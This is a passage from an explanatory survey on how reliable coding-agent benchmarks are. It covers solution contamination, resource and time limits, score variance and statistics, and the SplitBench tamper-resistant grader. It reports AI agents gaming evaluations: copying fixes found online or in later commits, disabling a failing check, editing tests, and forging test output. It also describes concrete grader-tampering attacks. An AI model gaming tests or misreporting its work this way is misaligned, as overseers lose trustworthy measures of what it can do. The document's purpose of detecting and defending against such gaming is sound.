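*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* compared scores on SWE-Bench Pro with and without the later commits in the repository's history. Without them, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 57.45% to 50.58%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each lost a little over three points, and other models hardly changed. The run-to-run differences of 2.2 to 6.0 points that Bjarnason and colleagues measured are large enough to account for the two smaller drops. Opus 4.6 displayed the fixing commit in only 4.67% of tasks but dropped 6.87 points, so either it also saw fixes in other ways or some of its drop was chance too.

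Deleting later commits does not remove every copy of the fix. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes agents that copied the missing code from a build folder or a second source folder, and the team also removed installed copies of the project. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports a different problem in SWE-smith, a collection of training tasks with artificial bugs. SWE-smith had added each bug as an uncommitted change on top of correct code, so an agent could remove the bug by undoing the change in Git.

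### The fix on the web

Even after the fix is removed from the image, it is usually still on GitHub. *Avalon-M1* reports an audit of 66 sessions on training tasks whose history had been scrubbed. In 24 of them, the model had downloaded the repository or the original change. In another set of tasks, 11 of the 19 sessions that earned full marks did so through network downloads. In training, such downloads do more harm than inflating a score, because rewarding the model for looking up the answer teaches it to do so again.

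In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old evaluation records for such cases. Hamin and Edelman, who describe the work, distinguish two kinds of cheating. In *solution contamination*, the agent gets information that reveals the answer. In *grader gaming*, it exploits a weakness in the scoring to earn a high score without doing the intended task. Both count as cheating even if the model broke no stated rule. NIST's *Background* to the work explains that cheating is judged by the evaluator's intent, because an unintended solution spoils the measurement even if the model acted innocently.

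CAISI used language models to search the records and had people confirm what the models found. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 succeeded twice after reading newer versions of the code it was supposed to fix. Claude Opus 4 looked at later commits in some runs, but never at the fix for its own task. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five tasks with patches that only satisfied the tests. In one of these, the bug report described a check that wrongly failed, and the model disabled the check.

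Several models also tried to edit the tests themselves. This never worked, because the grader restores the test files before it runs them. (Forging the report that the tests produce is a different trick, and restoring the files does not prevent it.)

CAISI found more cases of successful cheating on its security benchmarks. GPT-5 solved three hacking challenges, and o3 one, by finding published answers on the web. In another benchmark, agents had to exploit a specific flaw to affect a server, such as by making it unresponsive, but some overloaded the server instead. Agents succeeded through such cheating in at least 4.8% of the records from that benchmark, compared with about 0.3% for SWE-bench Verified. CAISI treats these figures as lower bounds because its search may have missed cases.

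### Cursor's experiment

The problem appears much larger in Cursor's 2026 results, which come from newer models and mostly from SWE-Bench Pro, than in the 2025 figures, where it seemed so minor that an evaluator could almost ignore it.

Jain's team used an AI auditor to check whether the agent had retrieved the known answer in 731 runs by Opus 4.8 Max (Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting). They gave the auditor the problem statement and a record of everything the agent did, but not whether the run had passed. The auditor flagged 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the answer.

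In 57% of all runs, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file online and reproduced the fix nearly word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the repository's history. One agent found a web page that showed the hidden tests together with the gold patch. Another obtained hidden test files and wrote the expected error message into its code.

A task from SWE-bench Multilingual shows how an agent can come to look for an existing fix. The task came from a 2019 bug report about jq, a program for processing structured data. The code under test predated the fix, but the image was built after it and had a newer copy of jq installed. When the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy, the bug did not appear, so the agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

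The team then built a stricter harness. Before the agent starts, the harness deletes the repository's history and replaces it with a single commit, and it restores the original history only for scoring. It also blocks the network, except for a proxy that lets the agent download libraries from approved package registries. The same models scored as follows, first in the standard harness and then in the strict one:

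| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% → 73.0% | 91.16% → 82.03% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% → 54.0% | 79.15% → 71.60% |
| Opus 4.6 | Down by less than 1 point | 76.33% → 76.06% |

Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, beat Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual by almost three points in the standard harness but lost by more than four in the strict one.

Opus 4.8 Max's score on SWE-Bench Pro dropped to 73%. It would have dropped to about 32% if the model had failed every task for which it retrieved the fix, so the model could probably have solved most of those tasks by itself. Roughly a quarter of the retrieved fixes seem to have made the difference between failing and passing.

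These numbers warrant caution. Cursor sells coding agents that compete with others, and Jain argues for benchmarks made from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But he also reported that Cursor's model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor was an AI model, and Jain gives no error rate for it, though the drop in scores does not depend on its judgement.

The drop also combines the effects of both restrictions, so it doesn't show how much came from removing the history and how much from restricting the network, although the audit points to the network. Part of the drop may not come from cheating, since the strict harness also removed the project's earlier history and access to documentation on the web, which can help an honest agent. The strict scores could still be too high if the proxy let agents download later releases of the projects from package registries. Registries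 carry such releases for many of the projects in these benchmarks, and CAISI had already seen o3 install the newest version of a library to read the corrected code.

Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models cheat far more. His data on Claude models fit that conclusion, but the drops for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual were all under four points, and GPT-5.5's were no larger than GPT-5.4's. His team also saw more attempts to cheat when it told the model to keep working without stopping. Differences in prompts and harnesses may explain why Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on SWE-Bench Pro in Cursor's test but almost seven in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, where only the later history was missing.

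Another group's result supports the overall size of the effect. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a separate revision of the benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which blocks code-hosting sites and hides leftover test files. With these leaks closed, 186 of one model's passes became failures, and only 15 failures became passes.

No harness can remove what a model memorized in training. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) gave models so little context that they should not have been able to find the right files to edit. They still found them, and did so six times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on the comparison tasks. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because of contamination.

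### When history and web access belong to the task

A fairly clear rule for evaluators is to keep the repository history from before the bug fix and remove everything after it. Programmers often read a project's history to see when and why a line changed, but they cannot read future commits. Superconductor adopted this rule after catching agents searching GitHub for the original pull request. Its clean-up keeps the earlier history, so agents can still use Git as they would in real work. Cursor instead leaves a single commit, which is safer against leaks but less realistic.

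Web access is harder to restrict selectively, because agents use it to install libraries, read documentation and look at the source code of their dependencies. Adams and colleagues tried blocking GitHub, but the steps that set up the agent and grade its work needed it too. The block worked against direct lookups on SWE-bench-style tasks, but agents then turned to web archives, other code hosts and package registries.

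Some searches are hard to classify as honest or cheating. In a graphics task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, Poolside's agent searched for similar problems and found a small published program on its author's website. The program had inspired the task, but the task is not a direct copy. Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating, because much of software engineering is connecting new problems to solved ones.

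Even copying the exact fix can be right. If a company maintains its own old version of Sphinx and runs into the duplicate places bug, the best response is to find and apply the official fix, because working out a new one would waste time. An evaluator who wants to know how well agents maintain old software should therefore let them search for the fix. But that search makes the result useless for measuring whether an agent can repair a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

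In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI reports that it now runs its coding evaluations fully offline but lets agents in its security evaluations install packages and visit approved sites. *Avalon-M1* describes rules that allow or deny individual hosts, paths and types of request, and that are tightened after setup, before the agent's first command. An offline run needs an image that already contains every library, which is one more reason to store complete images. Running offline also breaks the occasional task whose tests fetch something from the web.

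Adams and colleagues added a line to the prompt telling the agent not to use online solutions or copy from other parts of the repository's history. The model they tested, which was especially prone to cheating, cheated less but did not stop. They still recommend the line because it makes the rule explicit, so a grader can fairly penalise an agent that ignores it. Without such a rule, an evaluation may favour models that take such shortcuts over models that follow what the evaluator probably meant.

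Evaluators also have to report whether they allowed internet access. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with an internet connection while others ran it without one. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify either setting, and CAISI discovered the difference only by reading other evaluators' published transcripts.

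## Terminal-Bench: how machine limits and repeated runs change scores

Memory, like internet access, can differ between two evaluators without either noticing. An agent that runs out of memory may fail a task it could otherwise have solved, and readers cannot tell the reason from the final score.

The best evidence on how machine limits and repeated runs change scores comes from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The tasks range from compiling software to training models. Version 2.0, released in November 2025, has 89 tasks, each with a recommended number of processors and amount of memory.

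### Guaranteed allocation and hard limit

Evaluators usually run many containers at once on shared machines. Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing containers, accepts two memory figures for each one:

- The *guaranteed allocation* is the memory that Kubernetes sets aside for the container.
- The *hard limit* is the most that the container may use.

A container can use more memory than its guaranteed allocation if the machine has memory to spare. Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers* explains that a container that reaches its hard limit on processor time only has to wait, but if it exceeds its memory limit, the kernel may kill one or more of its processes.

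Suppose a task's author recommends 2 GiB of memory because the task normally needs about that much. If an evaluator sets only a 2 GiB limit, Kubernetes normally makes the guaranteed allocation 2 GiB too. The container then has no memory beyond the author's estimate. If the agent starts a test suite that needs 2.5 GiB for one second, the kernel can end the run, even if memory use would have stayed far below 2 GiB the rest of the time.

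Coding agents often produce such spikes. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured memory use every second during 144 runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with no limits in place. The agent's own software steadily used about 185 MB. Almost everything above that came from programs it started, such as tests and installers, in bursts of one or two seconds. In the most extreme case, a task from a medical imaging library, memory use averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB.

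Guaranteeing every container enough memory for its peak leaves most of that memory idle, but a hard limit near average use will get containers killed during the first large test run. A low guarantee with a much higher limit avoids both problems. However, containers share the memory above their guarantees, so the machine can still run short if too many of them spike at once.

### Anthropic's experiment

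Anthropic noticed the problem when its own Terminal-Bench scores did not match the official leaderboard. According to its *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's Kubernetes setup used each task's recommended resources as both the guaranteed amount and the maximum. The leaderboard ran on another company's sandboxes, which let tasks briefly exceed their limits.

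The team then ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, from the exact recommendations to no limit, keeping the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as recommended | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

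A p-value of 0.40 means that if the limits made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 40% of the time.

The 5.3-point fall in errors seems to explain only part of the 6-point rise in scores. Up to three times the recommendation, errors fell by 3.7 points but scores hardly moved, because most of the crashed runs were not heading for a correct solution anyway. Beyond that, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while scores rose by almost 4. At least two points of that rise must therefore come from runs that would have failed even without an infrastructure error. With more memory, the agent could install large libraries or run demanding tests, and some of its solutions needed them.

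Limits may still affect scores in the flat stretch at the start. Scores there differed by just under two points, and a real difference of that size could easily go undetected. Anthropic found the same pattern in its other models, though the size of the effect varied. It has not tested other companies' models rigorously.

One task, `bn-fit-modify`, shows how a memory limit can change what a benchmark measures. The agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some AI models begin by installing the usual Python libraries for data science. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

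Both approaches are reasonable, and a programmer with a normal laptop would probably choose the libraries. Under the tight limit, the task tests whether a model happens to choose the lean approach, while under the generous one it tests whether the model can fit the network by any means. One model could therefore beat another under one limit and lose to it under the other.

The effect is smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 of the benchmark's problems ten times each and varied the memory up to five times the baseline. Scores rose with each increase, by 1.54 points in total. Anthropic does not report whether that gain is statistically significant.

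Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of resources and a hard limit for each task, with the limit just high enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended resources met that criterion. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leads of less than three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their machines.

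### Time limits

A deadline works much like a memory limit. In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted a score that would have put its agent, OB-1, at the top of the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. It had given the agent 30 minutes for every task, while most tasks allowed five. This lengthened the deadline for 75 tasks and shortened it for three. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes this as an honest mistake. The maintainers removed the score, OpenBlock Labs reran the agent with the correct deadlines, and OB-1 took first place again.

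So the longer deadlines did not determine the ranking in that case, but they easily could have. Whoever runs an evaluation can usually edit its deadlines in a configuration file, without changing the agent, the tests or the container's isolation.

Tight deadlines also make results less repeatable, because an agent's time on the same task varies between runs. Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, and it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds. With a five-minute deadline, the first run would have failed and the other two would have had time to finish.

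Time limits can also make one harness look much worse than another. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re kept the OpenAI model fixed on a later version of Terminal-Bench and switched the harness from Codex to Terminus 2. Accuracy dropped by up to 29.9 points. Allowing more time for each task closed the gap, so they attribute the drop to the time limit rather than to ability.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev, similarly found that harnesses differed more in cost than in success. It tested two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For the same model, pass rates differed by at most eight points between harnesses, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. But one harness could use up to 40 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per solved task as another. The harnesses might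 therefore score about the same under a generous budget but very differently under a strict one.

### The same agent on the same machine

An agent's results vary between runs even when the machines and deadlines are identical. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports an extreme case in which one model's score on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1, although the evaluators reset the software to the same state before each run.

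Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 configurations, combining three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings. They ran each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between single runs. One configuration, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4%.

*Temperature* controls how much randomness a model uses when it picks the next token. At temperature 0 it always picks the likeliest one, which should in theory make its answers identical every time, but they still vary because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how they group requests. When the team lowered the temperature to 0, the standard deviation between runs rose in four of the six pairs of model and harness and fell in none. The change also cut one model's average score in one harness from 31.4%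 to 20.4%.

Small differences grow because each step of an agent's work depends on the previous ones. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, a model had to add a feature to Django's class for splitting lists into pages. Its reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, after which it planned to search for the class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

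A single average conceals how often this happens. Two further measures help: *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and *pass^k*, the chance that all $k$ succeed. Take the agent from the Sphinx example, which sorts the places correctly in seven of ten attempts. If an evaluator picks five of those ten at random, at least two must be correct, so pass@5 is 100%. The chance that all five are correct is

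$$\frac{\binom{7}{5}}{\binom{10}{5}} = \frac{21}{252} \approx 8.3\%.$$

In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt in one harness. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% figure matters to a programmer who can try several times and recognise a good patch, but someone who lets the agent work unsupervised should care more about the 15.5%.

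An agent's total score can also stay stable while its results on individual tasks vary. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of an early coding agent on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. Every run scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, but the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one run, so it was often solving different tasks each time.

### How precise is a score from 89 tasks?

Benchmark tasks are only a sample of the work that an agent might do. The *standard error* estimates how far a score typically falls from the score the agent would get on a very large number of similar tasks. If an agent attempts $n$ independent tasks and passes a share $p$ of them, the standard error is

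$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If an agent attempts each of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks once and passes 60% of them, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 89} \approx 0.052$, or 5.2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 50% to 70%.

Evaluators commonly run each task five times, which makes 445 attempts. Putting 445 into the formula reduces the standard error to 2.3 points. That is too low, because the formula is valid only for independent attempts, and five attempts at one task share the same difficulty.

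If the agent always solved the same 60% of the tasks and never solved the others, the second to fifth attempts would only repeat the result of the first, and the standard error would still be 5.2 points. The figure of 2.3 would be right only if the agent had the same 60% chance on every task. Real benchmarks lie between these two cases.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. If $x$ is the agent's true chance of passing a task, $\sigma^2$ is the variance between attempts at the same task, and $K$ is the number of attempts at each, then

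$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}}.$$

More attempts per task reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, the tasks' chances of being passed are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is 1/6. With 89 such tasks and five attempts at each, the standard error is 3.6 points, whereas treating the attempts as independent gives 2.4. Unlimited attempts would lower the standard error only to 3.1 points, so reducing it further requires more tasks.

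Evaluators can average the five results for each task and calculate the standard error from the 89 averages, without knowing either variance.

When the question is only which agent does better on these particular tasks, variation between runs is the only source of error. Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark, reports margins of this kind on the leaderboard in *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. In a copy from October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 64.8% ± 3.1, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 61.8% ± 2.9. Predicting which of them would do better on other terminal work involves more uncertainty than those margins suggest, because the choice of tasks then matters too.

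Miller recommends comparing two agents task by task when both have attempted the same tasks. Tasks that are hard for one agent are usually hard for the other, so much of the uncertainty about difficulty cancels out. In one of his examples, this reduces the variance of the difference in scores by a third without any extra runs.

Small leads still take many runs to confirm. For a difference of $\Delta$ points and a standard deviation of $s$ points between runs, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of full benchmark runs for each agent as

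$$N \geq 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, an evaluator needs nine runs to detect a two-point difference and 36 to detect a one-point difference. These run counts give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If results on single tasks vary as much on an 89-task benchmark, detecting a two-point difference would take about 50 runs.

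Few evaluators can pay for that. Opus 5.5's entry alone on Snorkel AI's leaderboard cost about $4,700. Evaluators will therefore often be unable to tell whether a small lead at the top of a leaderboard is real. In late November 2026, the top three models on Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* page, which reports the company's own runs, scored 67.2%, 65.2% and 64.1%. That version has 66 tasks, so each task is worth about 1.5 points.

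### Repairs and version numbers

Some failures come from faults in the tasks rather than from the agent or chance. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026), released in May 2026, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine had changed since version 2.0, even though their images were pinned, because they also relied on things from the internet. In eight, at least one valid approach could not finish consistently because the task had too few resources. Others had instructions that did not match their tests. One task's instructions called for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests expected a query for a different database system.

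The repairs raised the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 by about 12 points but had much less effect on the ranking of agents. Buchanan and colleagues compared 19 agents on both versions and found a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. A faulty benchmark can therefore rank agents fairly well while measuring their abilities inaccurately, although even with a correlation this high, agents ranked close together can change places.

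For version 4.0, released in August 2026, Terminal-Bench's maintainers adopted Anthropic's approach to setting resource limits. They ran the tasks with a lot of spare capacity, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. They also gave every task an eight-hour deadline, repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, leaving 66. Two of the eight had become too easy to distinguish between the latest models, and two had public solutions.

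The strongest models now rarely run out of time. But generous limits favour agents that use a lot of resources, so cost matters more when comparing scores. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 58.2%, but Astra cost about $3,300 and Sol about $600. Even with these limits, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time. It used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

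Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study, also ran the calibration experiments for version 4.0. Anthropic's models compete on the leaderboard, so a company with an interest in the result helped set the limits. This is not evidence of bias, and competitors can check the data, which are public.

Changing a benchmark makes it unclear which old scores are still comparable. Terminal-Bench's earlier version numbers, as its *Versioning* page explains, mainly identified a branch and commit on GitHub. In the new system, users can tell from the number what to do with existing results:

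| Part of the version that rises | What has changed | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| First (3.0.0 to 4.0.0) | Tasks, prompts, tools or the agent's resources | Run the agent again |
| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | The grader | Grade the saved work again |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation and other details that should not affect results | Keep them |

The first number in the version changed with 4.0 because the resources and the set of tasks had changed. Version 4.1 keeps the same 66 tasks but updates the graders, so evaluators can regrade old work without running the agents again. This is possible because, since version 3.0, the harness has saved the agent's output and graded it in a separate container. Under this system, the corrected test list for SWE-bench's Astropy task, which turned seven failures into passes, would have required a change to the second number.

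The third category includes pinning dependencies that could previously change. Old results remain comparable only if the pinned version behaves like the versions used in earlier runs. The category also includes fixes to reference solutions that passed on some runs and failed on others. To find such faults, a reviewer at Snorkel AI ran the reference solutions and graders in parallel and back to back, which exposed failures that would not have appeared in a single clean run.

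### What to report so that others can repeat a run

A benchmark's name and a percentage are not enough for another evaluator to reproduce a result. The report should also give:

- **The agent.** This means the model, its effort and temperature settings, the harness and the version of each. Dates help too. Anthropic has seen pass rates change with the time of day, probably because models respond more slowly when demand is high, though it has not measured the effect.
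- **The tasks.** The benchmark's full version number and the digests of its images identify them, along with any changes the evaluator made.
- **Memory.** Readers need the guaranteed allocation, the hard limit and how strictly the system enforced it. In the experiments for *AOS-Bench* (2026), containers had a recorded limit of 8 GiB but could exceed it. The prompt also told the agents how much memory they had, so anyone repeating the test with another limit would have to change the prompt as well.
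- **The processor.** Its type matters as well as the number of cores. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) found that the time agents' tools took on Terminal-Bench depended most on the speed of each core. The number of containers sharing the machine matters for the same reason.
- **Deadlines and network access.** Both can decide which approaches an agent is able to finish.
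- **Attempts.** The report should give the number of attempts at each task and explain how the evaluator calculated the margin of error.
- **Crashes.** Evaluators can count a crashed run as a failure, leave it out or repeat it.

How an evaluator counts crashed runs can change a score by more than many leaderboard gaps. Suppose an agent passes 60% of all its runs and 5.8% crash, the rate in Anthropic's strictest setting. Leaving out the crashed runs raises the score to 63.7%. That is probably too high, since Anthropic found that most such runs would have failed anyway.

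*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) is a good example of how to describe a test machine. It lists the processor, its 32 virtual cores, the 64 GiB of memory and the exact Docker version. It also explains that each process was capped at about 5.7 GiB to protect the host, and that this cap was neither a reservation nor an estimate of what the agent needed. It states that the evaluators did not record peak memory, so readers know not to treat 64 GiB as the minimum.

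Evaluators should also publish the result of every attempt at every task. Others can then compare their own agent task by task, as Miller recommends, and see whether a difference in score comes from many small changes or from a few tasks that ran out of memory.

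## SplitBench: keeping the grader out of the agent's reach

A score can be false even if the evaluator pins every image, matches every memory limit and publishes every attempt. The grader usually has to run a patch to find out whether it works, and the agent's code can interfere with the tests while it runs. The agent can do this without escaping its sandbox, because the tests run in the same environment as its code.

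The weakness is common. Wang, Li and colleagues report in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) that BenchJack, an automated system for attacking benchmarks, reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks.

SplitBench is a grading system that keeps the expected answers and the final decision away from the agent's code. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Who Grades the Agent?*, a preprint from November.

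### Three places to grade

The simplest design runs the tests in the agent's own container. Terminal-Bench 2.0 did this through Harbor, a framework for packaging and running agent tasks. When the agent stops, Harbor copies the tests into the container, runs them and reads the score from a file there. By then, the agent may have changed any program that the tests rely on. In one attack that Houlamy and colleagues describe, the agent replaces a program for downloading files. The test setup later uses the replacement, which installs a doctored test runner that reports success whatever the agent did.

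In a shared container, one test can also affect the next. The Terminal-Bench task `polyglot-c-py` requires a single file that works as both a Python program and a C program. The tests run the Python side and then the compiled C side in the same container, so the Python side can replace the compiled program with one that prints the expected answer. A file passed this way even though its C side printed nothing.

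A second design runs the tests in a fresh container. SWE-bench does this, as does DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 requests for new features in open-source projects. The harness applies the agent's patch to a clean copy of the project, so a replaced download program stays behind on the old machine. But the tests have to load the patch's code, which can alter the results before they reach the test log, where the harness reads the verdict. SWE-bench restores the original test files first, but Wang and colleagues showed that a short extra file in the patch survives this step and can turn almost every failure into a reported pass. A comment in SWE-bench's code warns that a patch can print false passes. The harness catches them only if the test command also ends with an error.

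SplitBench uses a third design, in which the agent's code only returns values. A program outside the container compares those values with the expected answers to determine whether the work passes.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much a fresh container helps on its own, using 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They told Claude Opus 5 to get full marks without doing the work, and a second model checked that each success was really a cheat. The table gives the share of cheating attempts that succeeded. For the last column, a weaker model had already found and repaired holes in each grader over up to 15 rounds.

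| What the attacker knew | Agent's container | Fresh container | Fresh container, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| The task and published attacks | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The task and the grading code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

A fresh container stops most attacks from a published list, but it does little against an attacker who has read the grading code. Such an attacker is realistic because many benchmarks' tests are public and may be in a model's training data. A fresh container might protect better if a careful task author set it up, since the automatic conversion in this experiment typically copied over the agent's whole working folder.

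### One task through SplitBench

Houlamy and colleagues explain their design with a DeepSWE task about ABS, a small scripting language. The agent has to extend the ABS interpreter, the program that runs ABS code, so that it can take every second character of a string. The expression `"abcdef"[::2]` must then return `"ace"`. In SplitBench, the task goes like this:

1. The agent edits the interpreter's source code in its own environment. It can try out as many expressions as it likes, but these trials do not count.
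2. When the agent has finished and its environment has stopped, SplitBench compares the interpreter's repository with the original image. It collects the files that changed, leaving out test files and compiled programs.
3. SplitBench copies the collected files onto a fresh copy of the original image, builds the interpreter once and saves the result.
4. For each group of tests, SplitBench starts a new environment from the saved copy, without network access. A trusted program called the *Oracle* sends in the expressions, including `"abcdef"[::2]`, but not the values they should give.
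5. A small program in the environment, the *adapter*, runs the interpreter on each expression and returns whatever comes out.
6. Outside the environment, the Oracle checks that the returned value is `"ace"`.

In the original benchmark, one test file contains the expression, the expected value and the comparison, and that file is kept where the agent's code runs. SplitBench moves the expected value and the comparison out of there. Doing this for the whole ABS task required rewriting 12 tests with 109 inputs, which run in four groups.

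SplitBench assumes that the agent's code has taken over everything in the test environment, including the adapter, and can send back any message. Reporting that all tests passed has no effect, because the Oracle checks only values. To return `"ace"`, the code must compute the answer or already have it.

The other attacks fail at earlier steps. The replaced download program is outside the interpreter's repository, so SplitBench never collects it. The two sides of `polyglot-c-py` run in separate environments, and neither can change the other.

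The agent's code might also try to crash the Oracle with a malicious reply. SplitBench therefore accepts only replies in a fixed format and under a size limit. A reply containing a huge number could still have exhausted the host's memory, because one Oracle used that number to decide how much memory to reserve. An AI reviewer found the mistake, and every Oracle now runs under a memory limit.

A crash, a timeout or a malformed reply in the test environment counts as a failure, since the agent's code could have caused it. Running out of memory also counts as a failure, even if the solution is correct. If the container software itself fails, the attempt gets no verdict.

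SplitBench stores every reply, and the Oracle always returns the same verdict for the same reply, so evaluators can recompute a result later without rerunning the agent's code. Rerunning code like the unsorted Sphinx patch, however, may produce a different reply.

While the agent works, it reaches its model through a relay outside its environment. The relay adds the access key to each request, much as the proxy in Docker Sandboxes does, and by default passes on only requests to run the model. Providers also offer file storage and web search through the same connection, which an agent could use to leave notes for a later run or look up the solution.

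### Converting two existing benchmarks

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE 1.1, and succeeded with 180. AI agents did most of the converting, at a median cost of about $10 per task. For each task, one instance of Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the grading and another reviewed it, looking for ways to break it, until the reviewer had no more objections. The converting agent's first draft was rarely good enough. The reviewer objected at least once to 173 of the 180 conversions and found a security problem in 67 of them.

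Nearly all of the 22 failures were in Terminal-Bench. Fourteen tasks did not fit the design, for example because they required a running service or had a speed target. The other eight failed for reasons such as task size or a reference solution that did not pass its own tests.

To check that the converted tasks still graded ordinary work as the originals did, the team had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol attempt them. The team then graded each attempt's files with both SplitBench and the *native grader*, which came with the benchmark. The two graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%).

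Most of the 18 disagreements favour SplitBench. In twelve, the agent had changed the test files to fit its code or had added tests that did not compile. The native grader ran the tests as the agent had left them, while SplitBench used the original tests. In five, the native tests crashed and the grader recorded a pass anyway. In the last, the patch passed or failed depending on the order in which its parallel parts ran.

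The 98.7% agreement rate is slightly high because it excludes seven comparisons in which SplitBench rejected GPT-6.1 Sol's files due to a mistake in two conversions. Counting these as disagreements would lower the rate to 98.2%. The 98.7% also excludes five tasks whose native tests check something a copy of the files does not contain, such as a server the agent left running.

The tasks also seem about as hard as before. Sonnet 5.5 passed 121 and 120 tasks in two runs under the native graders, and 118 and 125 under SplitBench. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 142 in both native runs, and 140 and 134 under SplitBench. Differences of this size are normal between runs, although SplitBench's tighter network rules may occasionally have made an agent fail a task it would otherwise have passed.

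### Attacks on the converted tasks

For each conversion, the converting agent also wrote attacks that tried to pass by tampering with the grading. The native graders accepted 230 of the 429 attacks, and SplitBench accepted none.

The count of zero successful attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team admitted a conversion only if SplitBench rejected every attack written for it. Any attack that worked would have led to a repair instead of being counted. The 230 is more informative because it shows that more than half of a fairly routine set of tampering attempts would have passed in the original benchmarks.

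A separate campaign was a harder test. Opus 5.5 attacked each of the 180 finished tasks twice, once with a description of SplitBench and once with the task's full grading code as well. It never saw the expected answers. Opus 5.5's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts, leaving 139 with limited knowledge and 168 with full knowledge. SplitBench rejected 117 of the former (84%) and 126 of the latter (75%). The rest passed without solving the task:

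| Reason for the false pass | Limited knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Weak tests in the original task | 14 | 33 |
| Answers that were already public | 7 | 5 |
| Faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Mistake in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Flaw in SplitBench itself | 0 | 0 |

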